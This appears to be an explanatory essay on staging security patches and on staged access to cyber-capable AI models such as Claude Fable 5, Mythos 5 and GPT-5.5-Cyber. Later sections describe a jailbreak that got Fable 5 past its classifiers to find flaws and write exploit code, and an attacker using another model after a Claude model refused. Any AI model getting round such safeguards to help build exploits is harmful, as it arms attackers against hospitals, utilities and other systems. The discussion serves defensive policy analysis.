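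2. They patch 3,000 live servers. For two days, monitoring software compares these with unpatched servers, looking for crashes, error pages and slow responses.
3. If any of these measures passes a limit that the engineers set beforehand, the rollout stops automatically.
4. Otherwise, the patch goes to another 15,000 servers and, a day later, to the remaining 42,000.

Engineers set the limits beforehand because someone with a deadline to meet can explain away almost any bad sign.

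The company also needs a way to undo the patch. Reinstalling the old version brings back the vulnerability, so it helps to undo as little as possible. Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback can reverse a single faulty change in a Windows update and leave the rest in place. But if the fault is in the security fix itself, the owner must accept either the fault or the vulnerability.

Some patches are hard to undo. A new version may convert stored data to a format that the old version can't read, and a machine that no longer starts can't receive an instruction to undo the patch. DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), which binds the UK's Department for Work and Pensions and its suppliers, therefore requires a backup or restore point for each patch. It also requires automated changes to reverse themselves if a service degrades badly afterwards.

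### How large the first group should be

If a patch breaks a fraction $p$ of machines, independently of one another, the chance that a first group of $n$ machines shows at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a patch that breaks one machine in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 gives a chance of about 95%.

| Machines in the first group | Patch breaks 1 in 100 | Patch breaks 1 in 1,000 | Patch breaks 1 in 10,000 |
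|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of machines. A hospital with 300 computers can't expect to find a fault that breaks one in 1,000 even if it patches all of them, but it probably won't suffer from the fault either. A small organisation mainly needs to catch faults that break a large share of its machines. Patching thirty computers is enough to catch a fault that breaks one in ten.

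Engineers also have to recognise that the patch caused the failure. Suppose five servers in 1,000 crash on an ordinary day, and the patch causes one more to crash. A group of 3,000 would then have about 15 crashes without the patch and 18 with it, but the daily number often varies by more than three anyway. The group would need about 45,000 servers before the extra crashes clearly stood out. But a healthy server almost never fails to restart, so one or two such failures are a good reason to stop the rollout.

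Checking more measures catches more faults, but it also causes more false alarms. If the software checks 20 unrelated measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is an 18% chance that a false alarm will stop the rollout of a good patch.

This all assumes that the first group resembles the rest, and often it doesn't. Many organisations begin with the IT department's computers. Suppose a patch breaks one in ten of the computers that use an old label printer, and 1% of the organisation's computers have one. The patch then breaks one computer in 1,000 overall. But if nobody in IT has such a printer, the fault won't appear in the first group, however large it is. An administrator who includes 30 computers with label printers has a 96% chance of seeing the fault. Nobody can list every unusual set-up in advance, so it also helps to choose some machines at random.

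Patching a larger group of servers doesn't reveal slow failures any sooner. If a patched server uses up its memory and crashes after ten days, 3,000 servers will all look healthy after two days. Other faults appear only when a machine restarts or when the accounts department runs its month-end reports. Engineers can put a few test servers under unusually heavy load to use up the memory sooner, but some faults will still take time to appear.

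During an attack at the illustrative rate of 0.1% a day, each day of waiting would let attackers compromise about 57 of the 57,000 unpatched servers. A patch that breaks one server in 1,000 would break about 60 of the company's servers, so it's hardly worth waiting a day to find such a fault. It is worth waiting to find a fault that would break every server, but this takes only a handful of machines and often only a few minutes. An emergency rollout can therefore be very fast and still avoid breaking every server.

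### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

The update was a small file of rules for recognising new attack techniques, not a software patch. CrowdStrike's Falcon program, which watches for signs of attack from inside the Windows kernel, regularly receives such files. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that they did not have to pass the same internal tests and reviews as the company's software.

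CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule. The definition of these rules listed 21 pieces of information to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first rules used a wildcard for the last piece. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing information.

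One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st piece of data. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the rule because it also expected Falcon to supply 21 pieces. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it went past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

The file was available for 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it protected the machines that had not yet received it. But many of the others crashed again each time they started, so people had to go to them and delete the file by hand. The number of Windows machines running Falcon and connected to CrowdStrike took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

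Even a tiny first group would almost certainly have revealed this fault, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of those machines and paused for an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The success of several earlier rules of the same type was misleading, because none of them had used the faulty part of the program.

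CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step, it waits and collects data, and it can withdraw a rule that causes crashes, false alarms or slow performance. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. Previously, even customers who delayed new versions of Falcon received new rules immediately. CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't give the size of the rings or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't tell how rare a fault the company would catch.

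These waits hold back new rules when customers need them most, just after attackers have started using a new technique. But a file of rules or settings can do as much damage as new software, as Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 also showed.

In November 2024, Microsoft announced that antivirus makers in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects. The 2025 version of the programme also requires them to test how they would respond to an incident. Microsoft is also developing ways for security products to do more of their work outside the kernel, where a fault might stop the product without crashing the whole computer.

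### How Windows, Chrome and the iPhone spread updates

Makers of widely used software can learn from millions of machines, but they stage updates in quite different ways. The table gives the latest published group sizes and waits, though some figures are several years old.

| | Windows | Chrome | iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular security updates | Monthly | Weekly, with a trial of two a week | No fixed schedule |
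| Who goes first | 1% of an organisation's machines, then 9%, then 90% (Autopatch defaults, 2022) | A small share of users, for major versions (2023) | People who look for the update |
| Wait before the largest group | Nine days | About a week | One to four weeks (2022) |
| Patching without a restart | In eight months of the year, with hotpatching | In development | Not for ordinary updates |
| In an emergency | Unscheduled update, with shorter waits | Unscheduled release | Small separate fix that users can remove |

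Windows Autopatch is Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers. Under its 2022 defaults, an organisation with 10,000 computers would have 100 in the first live group. With a group that size, there is a 63% chance of seeing a fault that breaks one machine in 100, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that breaks one in 1,000. The default nine-day wait is also too long for flaws that attackers want to exploit, since attacks usually start within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec reports. Administrators can shorten the waits, and the service can use reliability data to contain a problem before it spreads.

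Hotpatching changes a program's code in memory while it runs, without a restart. This removes a common reason for delay, since people put off restarting a computer they are using. Some updates still need a restart, normally once a quarter.

Microsoft also lets administrators test the new features and improvements in a monthly update about two weeks early. These previews leave out the new security fixes, so attackers learn nothing about the flaws from them. Administrators who use the previews have fewer unfamiliar changes to check on release day, which matters more as Windows updates grow. In July 2026, Microsoft advised customers to move from fixed patching schedules towards continuous patching based on risk.

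Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two successive versions of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Chrome's code is largely public, so attackers can read a fix before users have it, and an ordinary change takes weeks to reach most users. Google therefore adds serious fixes directly to the current version, and in July 2026 it began testing two security releases a week instead of one.

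In September, Google also began releasing major versions of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four, including on phones. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) presents this partly as a response to the growing number of fixes, but Digital Watch's *Chrome moves to rapid releases as Google responds to AI disruption* attributes it mainly to competition from AI-driven browsers. Security is therefore only part of the reason for the change, and the twice-weekly security releases are a clearer response to AI-found flaws.

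Smaller releases make it easier to work out which change caused a problem, but they leave less time for slow failures to appear. With two releases a week, a fault that takes ten days to emerge may appear only after newer versions have replaced the one that introduced it.

Releasing fixes faster helps little if people don't restart Chrome. Google needs one or two days to assess a security bug and write, test and release a fix, and the wait for a restart can add considerably to that. Google is working on replacing Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself when an update is waiting and the user has closed every window.

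Apple relies more on volunteers. In 2022, its software chief, Craig Federighi, told a customer that people who look for an iPhone update get it immediately, while phones that update automatically get it one to four weeks later, after Apple has received feedback. The volunteers are a very large first group, but they probably have newer phones than average.

Apple can send small fixes for urgent flaws separately from its regular system updates. In July 2023, it sent one for a browser flaw that attackers were already using, but some popular websites no longer recognised the updated browser and stopped working properly. Apple withdrew the fix and released a corrected one within days. Users could also remove the faulty fix themselves without uninstalling other system updates.

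### What governments ask for

In June 2026, CISA replaced its single deadline for most exploited flaws with several, including one of three days. Under the directive (CISA, 2026), an agency considers for each flaw whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them total control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes five levels of urgency.

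| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, and check for intruders | Attackers already exploit the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | Some other high-risk cases, such as an automatable flaw that gives total control of a machine on the internet |
| 14 days | Most other exploited flaws and some serious unexploited ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal machine |
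| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so they must meet the full set of deadlines from about 7 December 2026. CISA first used the shortest deadline two days after issuing the directive, when it gave agencies three days to patch a maximum-severity flaw in Ivanti software, according to SC Media.

Three days is enough for a staged rollout if the first group waits hours instead of days. But the agency also has to find every affected machine and check for intruders. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains why staff should save evidence from a machine's memory before patching it: turning off the machine erases that evidence.

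Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Under the directive, taking a machine off the internet can lengthen its deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that agencies can also contact CISA if a patch would be very difficult to install.

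The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in May 2026 in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to start with internet-facing systems and automate updates where they can. The NCSC's general guidance is to update by default. The 2024 version suggested installing updates within five days for internet-facing software, seven for operating systems and applications, and 14 for internal systems.

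The NCSC also wants organisations to test updates without delaying the rollout, according to Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024). Organisations can do both if they use the first group of live machines as the test. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC's policy of updating by default has an exception for safety-critical systems.

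In June, the heads of cyber security agencies in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called for faster patching in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The statement warns that delays are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles, but doesn't mention the risk of a bad patch. On its own, this warning could push a hospital or power company to install an untested update. But the statement also advises isolating systems that don't need outside connections, which is often the safer first step for such equipment.

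The DWP gives its staff more explicit instructions. For the most serious flaws, staff must block the attack within 12 hours and install the patch within five days of its release on systems with continuous automated monitoring. The deadline for older systems is seven days. Blocking the attack first gives staff time to test the patch without leaving the machine exposed, as long as the block works.

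The DWP normally requires staged installation but lets staff skip it for emergency patches. This exception seems a mistake, because installing a patch on even ten machines a few minutes before the rest could reveal a fault like CrowdStrike's. Staff in a hurry are also more likely to miss a fault in testing.

### Waiting periods for open-source packages

A new release may be malicious, which gives developers who build products from open-source packages another reason to delay updates. In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up a password and published versions that tried to steal cryptocurrency. People noticed and removed these versions within about two hours, so developers who waited a day to update avoided them.

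Cooldowns take advantage of this quick detection, but they also postpone any security fixes in the new releases.

The benefits and risks of waiting to install new releases may be nearly equal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company installs 500 package releases a year, and one release in 50,000 is malicious. If waiting a week avoids 80% of malicious releases, it prevents an average of 0.008 compromises a year. Suppose also that 20 of the 500 releases fix vulnerabilities, and that attackers have a 0.005% chance per day of exploiting each unpatched vulnerability against the company. Delaying those fixes by a week then causes an average of 0.007 compromises a year. If AI helps maintainers find and fix twice as many vulnerabilities, the delay causes 0.014 compromises a year and does more harm than good. With that many fixes, a two-day wait would cause only 0.004 and might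 still avoid most malicious releases.

GitHub's update tool exempts security updates from the wait, but only if they are identified as vulnerability fixes. If maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, the tool treats the fix as a routine update and delays it, although attackers can still find the fix in the code.

Exemptions can also be too broad or too narrow. The JavaScript package manager pnpm lets developers exempt a package by name, but an attacker who takes over that package gets the same exemption. A fix may depend on a new version of a second package that has no exemption, so the update still has to wait. Developers who approve exemptions by hand could fall for a malicious release labeled as an urgent fix. Relying on advisories that someone outside the project has reviewed reduces this risk, but the review takes time.

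Google is taking the opposite approach with Chrome. In 2026, it began automatically updating the browser's more than 2,300 outside dependencies to their latest versions because it considered waiting for vulnerability notices too slow. It uses safety signals about open-source packages to look for other risks. This could work better than a fixed wait if the signals reliably identify malicious releases, but Google has not published how often they do.

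### Two schedules for the same flaw

The image library flaw shows why two organisations might reasonably choose very different schedules. The hosting company has 60,000 servers on the internet, and attackers have started sending them malformed pictures. The hospital has ten newer scanners that use the same library, but outsiders cannot reach them directly.

| | Hosting company's servers | Hospital's scanners |
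|---|---|---|
| First protection | Filter on uploaded pictures, within two hours | Isolation from the rest of the network, the same day |
| Testing before live use | 30 minutes on copies of websites | The maker's certification, then a set of test scans |
| First live group | 60 varied servers for 30 minutes | One scanner for a week |
| Later groups | 3,000 servers for an hour, then the rest over six hours | Three scanners a week |
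| Reason to stop | Two servers fail to restart, or errors double | Any wrong, missing or refused image |
| Way back | Old version, with the filter still on | Saved copy of the old software, with the maker's engineer present |
| Finished | Within a day | Four weeks after certification |

The hosting company should accept a higher risk of small faults. Testing the patch on 60 servers has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that breaks one server in 20, and the company can repair rarer failures afterwards. Suppose attackers would compromise 1% of unpatched servers a day, or about 25 an hour, and the filter stops 90% of these attacks. The two hours of testing and waiting then lead to about five more compromises. If an outage on one server is as harmful as a compromise, this delay is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 12,000 chance of preventing an outage on every server. If a compromise is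 ten times as harmful, the threshold is one in 1,200, which is still a small risk for a patch written in a hurry.

Before patching, the company should save evidence from any server that shows signs of a break-in, since reinstalling the software could destroy it.

A bad patch could do more harm at the hospital than at the hosting company. A size check like the one in the earlier example could stop doctors from opening the largest scans. A first group of one scanner is too small to reveal rare faults, so the hospital depends on the maker's tests and on reports from other hospitals. Patching at most three scanners a week also keeps most of them available if the update fails.

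The scanners have to be isolated from outside files as well as from the internet. A patient might bring a disc of images from another hospital, and one of those files could contain the attack. Staff can open outside images on a separate patched computer and save them as new files before sending them to a scanner.

Tenable reads CISA's three-day deadline as applying even to internal systems if attackers are already exploiting the flaw to take full control of machines. A hospital run by a US federal agency would then probably need to disconnect its scanners to meet the deadline while it waits for a certified patch. A private hospital can keep the limited connection, but if intruders get into its network, it should disconnect the scanners and move images by hand until the maker finishes testing.

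## Giving defenders the AI tools first

A hosting company or a hospital can schedule a patch only after someone has found the flaw. An AI company that stages access to its model tries to help defenders earlier, while they are still searching for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to a closed list of organisations. In June, it added a public version that blocks dangerous requests.

### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

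Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to these partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners used the model mainly to search their own code for vulnerabilities.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access. Many came from industries that had few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them based on how much harm an attack could do, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

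In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and declared the safeguards ready. The change was probably less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. But the quick release left outsiders little time to test the final version.

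Fable 5 and the restricted-access Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has no such blocks on security work, and Glasswing partners got it first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for letting other security teams apply.

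Three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government had barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those employed by Anthropic, and that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's blocks and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities.

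The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had won approval to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners, including those abroad. A foreign power company that had just joined Glasswing could therefore lose access to the model suddenly and wait longer than an American one to get it back. Defenders who rely on a restricted model for patching need a plan for working without it.

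### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) argues against concentrating defensive capabilities in a few hands. The company widened access by a different route, offering most defenders its general model, GPT-5.5, with fewer restrictions once they have passed its checks. This scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of the larger Daybreak programme, which also includes a code-scanning tool and the open-source work of Patch the Planet.

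A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more permissive and better at security work than the ordinary model. In return, these users accept stricter vetting, closer monitoring and limits on what they use it for.

| Who gets access, June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Fable 5, with an older model answering most security requests | GPT-5.5 with its normal restrictions |
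| Vetted security professionals | Publicly available models with fewer blocks | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber |
| A smaller, more closely vetted group | Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted | GPT-5.5-Cyber |

OpenAI also lets about 30 security companies and consultancies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into what they sell. Their customers benefit from the model without using it directly, so a school could get some of the benefit through an ordinary security contract. This also means OpenAI has fewer organisations to vet.

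Both companies have kept this tiered arrangement for later models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has the three levels described earlier. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

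### The case for a head start

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 IAPS paper, proposed "differential access", or getting useful AI capabilities to defenders sooner, or in a stronger form, than to attackers. Under this proposal, developers would offer low-risk tools widely and riskier ones to vetted users. They would withhold the most dangerous tools from nearly everyone, but still look for ways to help a few trusted defenders. Glasswing began close to the strict end of that range, and Fable 5 is nearer the middle.

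The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained why such restrictions can only be temporary in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first company to reach a new capability spends heavily on it, but the cost of matching it then falls until many others can afford to. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants people to use it to prepare for almost anyone having the capability. One hint of how quickly costs fall is that Mythos 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, released two months earlier.

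Giving defenders the AI tools first reduces harm only if they use the extra time, attackers cannot get the restricted model, and nobody releases a comparable one too soon.

### Whether defenders use the time

Defenders clearly searched harder for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs rated high or critical from 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so some of the increase may reflect more searching.

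Epoch AI thought older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, where maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. If public models can find most flaws, paying for more scanning would give defenders much of the same benefit without restricting a model.

The evidence is clearer for exploit development, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier models. This is a better argument for restricting access, because attackers need working exploits more than defenders do. But a working exploit also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms.

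Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly, with only about 12% of those in open-source projects patched. This delay leaves systems exposed if attackers get a comparable model before the fixes are installed. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders find the image library's flaw one month after getting the model, the maintainers publish a patch three months later, and the unpatched share then halves every 20 days. If attackers get a comparable model after seven months, only about 4% of systems are still vulnerable. If they get it after five months, the figure is about 35%, and after three months it is 100%, because there is no patch yet.

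A head start that is slightly shorter than the time needed for repairs may help very little. Faster searching helps only a bit, because 12% of systems would still be vulnerable after five months even if defenders had found the flaw on the first day. Even a long head start does not protect owners who install the patch late.

### How long the lead lasts

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If the trend has continued, a typical leading model would have reached that level around November 2026, though any time from July 2026 to May 2027 is plausible.

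Some observers thought the lead was much shorter. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful. Epoch AI examined similar comparisons with the ordinary GPT-5.5 and found that some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that several tests were too easy to separate the best models. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months, which overlaps with the range for Mythos Preview.

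Defenders keep their head start, however, until attackers can freely use a comparable model. OpenAI catching up with Anthropic does not end it, because OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber model. Attackers are most likely to get that access through an open-weight model, which people can download, run in private and strip of its safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within six to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. If Chinese models lag by seven months, the figure IAPS cited, they would reach that class in about November.

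In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and The Next Web reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version scored 33%. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the public release of the weights to 4 November, almost exactly seven months after Mythos Preview.

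One test can't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview at developing exploits for well-defended software. Still, Kimi improved enormously in one generation, even though its developer was trying to limit this skill. Anyone with the weights can also try to train it on the missing material, and the gap between 81% and 90.5% suggests how much they might gain.

Many attacks don't require a Mythos-class model. DeepSeek V4 Pro helped Madhavapeddy produce an exploit in August after a Claude model had refused, and the exploit_agent framework ran partly on models that its operator hosted privately. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The head start that began in April is probably nearly over, if it has not ended already. AI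 companies can give defenders another head start with each stronger model, but that does not help with flaws that defenders found in the spring and have still not fixed.

### Ways around the restriction

An attacker could steal a partner's login, copy the model, or bypass the classifiers on the public version. As with leaks from an embargo list, stolen logins become more likely as the group grows. At an illustrative risk of 1% per partner per year, the chance of at least one stolen login in a year rises from about 39% with 50 partners to 87% with 200.

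A stolen account does less lasting damage than a leaked flaw, because the AI company can close the account once it notices the theft. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot misuse that is visible only across many requests. But the company could not take back a stolen copy of the model. Competitors can also gradually copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Fable 5's classifiers screen for that too.

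In June, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including the older Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from the jailbreak that other models did not already provide.

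Anthropic had designed the classifiers to allow for such failures. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the limit still finds nothing dangerous. A universal jailbreak is a much greater worry because it would unlock a whole class of attacks. Outside researchers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one before the launch and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually and hopes to make the work slow and expensive enough to detect.

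Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon case would score low on the first of these. An agreed scale might have prevented the 18-day shutdown over that case, but only if the government had accepted the rating. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in low ratings for jailbreaks of its own products.

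### Who gets left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations were in Glasswing after the June expansion. If 200,000 need the tools, Glasswing included about one in a thousand of them. The earliest partners were mostly very large companies.

Choosing large software makers does protect many other people. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital that has never heard of Glasswing gets the patch. But Microsoft can't check the hospital's own settings for flaws, or the program that a local contractor wrote for it ten years ago. OpenAI's arrangement with security companies could help hospitals with these if they can afford the companies' services.

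Access also depends on a country's alliances. In the month before its June announcement, OpenAI set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. A water utility in a country without such a partnership may run the same software. Giving some governments access would be a security risk, because they could use the model to attack. But their utilities and hospitals still need protection, and exclusion gives them a good reason to use open-weight models instead.

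The companies choosing the defenders also profit from the programme. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing, after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. Calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of publicity, and the essay *Against credulous AI hype* advises treating all documents that accompany a new model as advertising. But restricting a model also hurts the company, which loses sales and annoys customers by blocking their requests. Outsiders can't easily separate commercial motives from safety motives, so it makes more sense to ask whether anyone independent has confirmed the model's capabilities.

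The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks, although it completed the harder one in only three of ten attempts. Curl's maintainers and Epoch AI supplied more sceptical evidence. All of this evidence concerns what the model can do in tests. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but saw little evidence for the wider alarm about real-world attacks. Outsiders still can't see how well the vetting works or how often the monitoring misses an attacker.

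The safeguards hinder honest researchers. Suppose 5% of a million Fable 5 sessions trigger a classifier, and 100 of the million involve a real attacker. Even if the classifiers catch all 100, the other 49,900 flagged sessions, or 99.8%, belong to people with no bad intentions. These users still get an answer from the older model, which is enough for most work. But the stricter classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

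Vetting works for a professional whose employer can vouch for them. It works less well for volunteer maintainers and for independent researchers who report flaws under a pseudonym, and these people find many important vulnerabilities. If they switch to an open-weight model, as Madhavapeddy did, the work continues but the AI company can't monitor it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A head start of several months is too short for some repairs. AI has begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Fixing such a weakness means replacing the algorithm in every program and device that uses it, and both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm before either can stop using the old one.

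Until recently, such findings were safe to publish. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One badly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK result by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, but experts had to examine the AES result carefully.

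Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details, and neither will publish its methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers.

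This case is unusually favourable for staged disclosure. The replacement is already public and relies on different mathematics, so everyone can start switching while the weakness stays secret, whereas a software patch reveals the flaw it fixes. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for immediately accelerating the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

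But secrecy has made it harder to act sensibly on the warning. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or explained how badly they are weakened, so an administrator can't tell which systems to convert first. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that people online responded to the lack of detail with rumours that the main forms of public-key encryption had collapsed, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

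The timing added to the confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on some post-quantum algorithms. The attack would need quantum computers far more powerful than any that exist. Within two days, the public heard both that the new algorithms had a weakness and that adopting them was urgent.

Some data may be at risk even if nobody can use the secret weaknesses yet, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A well-known rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca describes the problem. Let $x$ be the number of years data must stay secret, $y$ the years until its owner has switched to new encryption, and $z$ the years until someone can break the old kind. Some data will come out too early if

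$$x + y > z$$

Suppose a hospital must keep its scans secret for 20 years, needs three years to switch encryption, and now uses a kind that someone will break in ten years. An eavesdropper who records a scan on the last day before the switch can read it seven years later, 13 years too soon. Switching faster would protect more scans, but not those already recorded. This danger exists only if the weaknesses affect encryption and not just digital signatures, and the companies have not said which they affect.

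The US government may also have tried to stage the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to pause this work and leave further research to a small team in close contact with the NSA. The companies' statement did not announce a pause and defended testing as a way to find weaknesses early. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and denied that it was slowing AI.

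Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports holding back dangerous details while people prepare but opposes slowing the research. Her main reason, given in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), is that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made the related point in July that much of the world is choosing new algorithms now, so this is the best time to learn which ones are weak (quoted in Willison, 2026).

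Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months, which supports Goldwasser's view. A third could do the same, and a pause at two American companies would not stop it. The case for a pause depends on how far behind the others are. If no one else will have a strong enough model for a year, a pause could give owners time to switch before anyone develops further attacks that thieves could steal.

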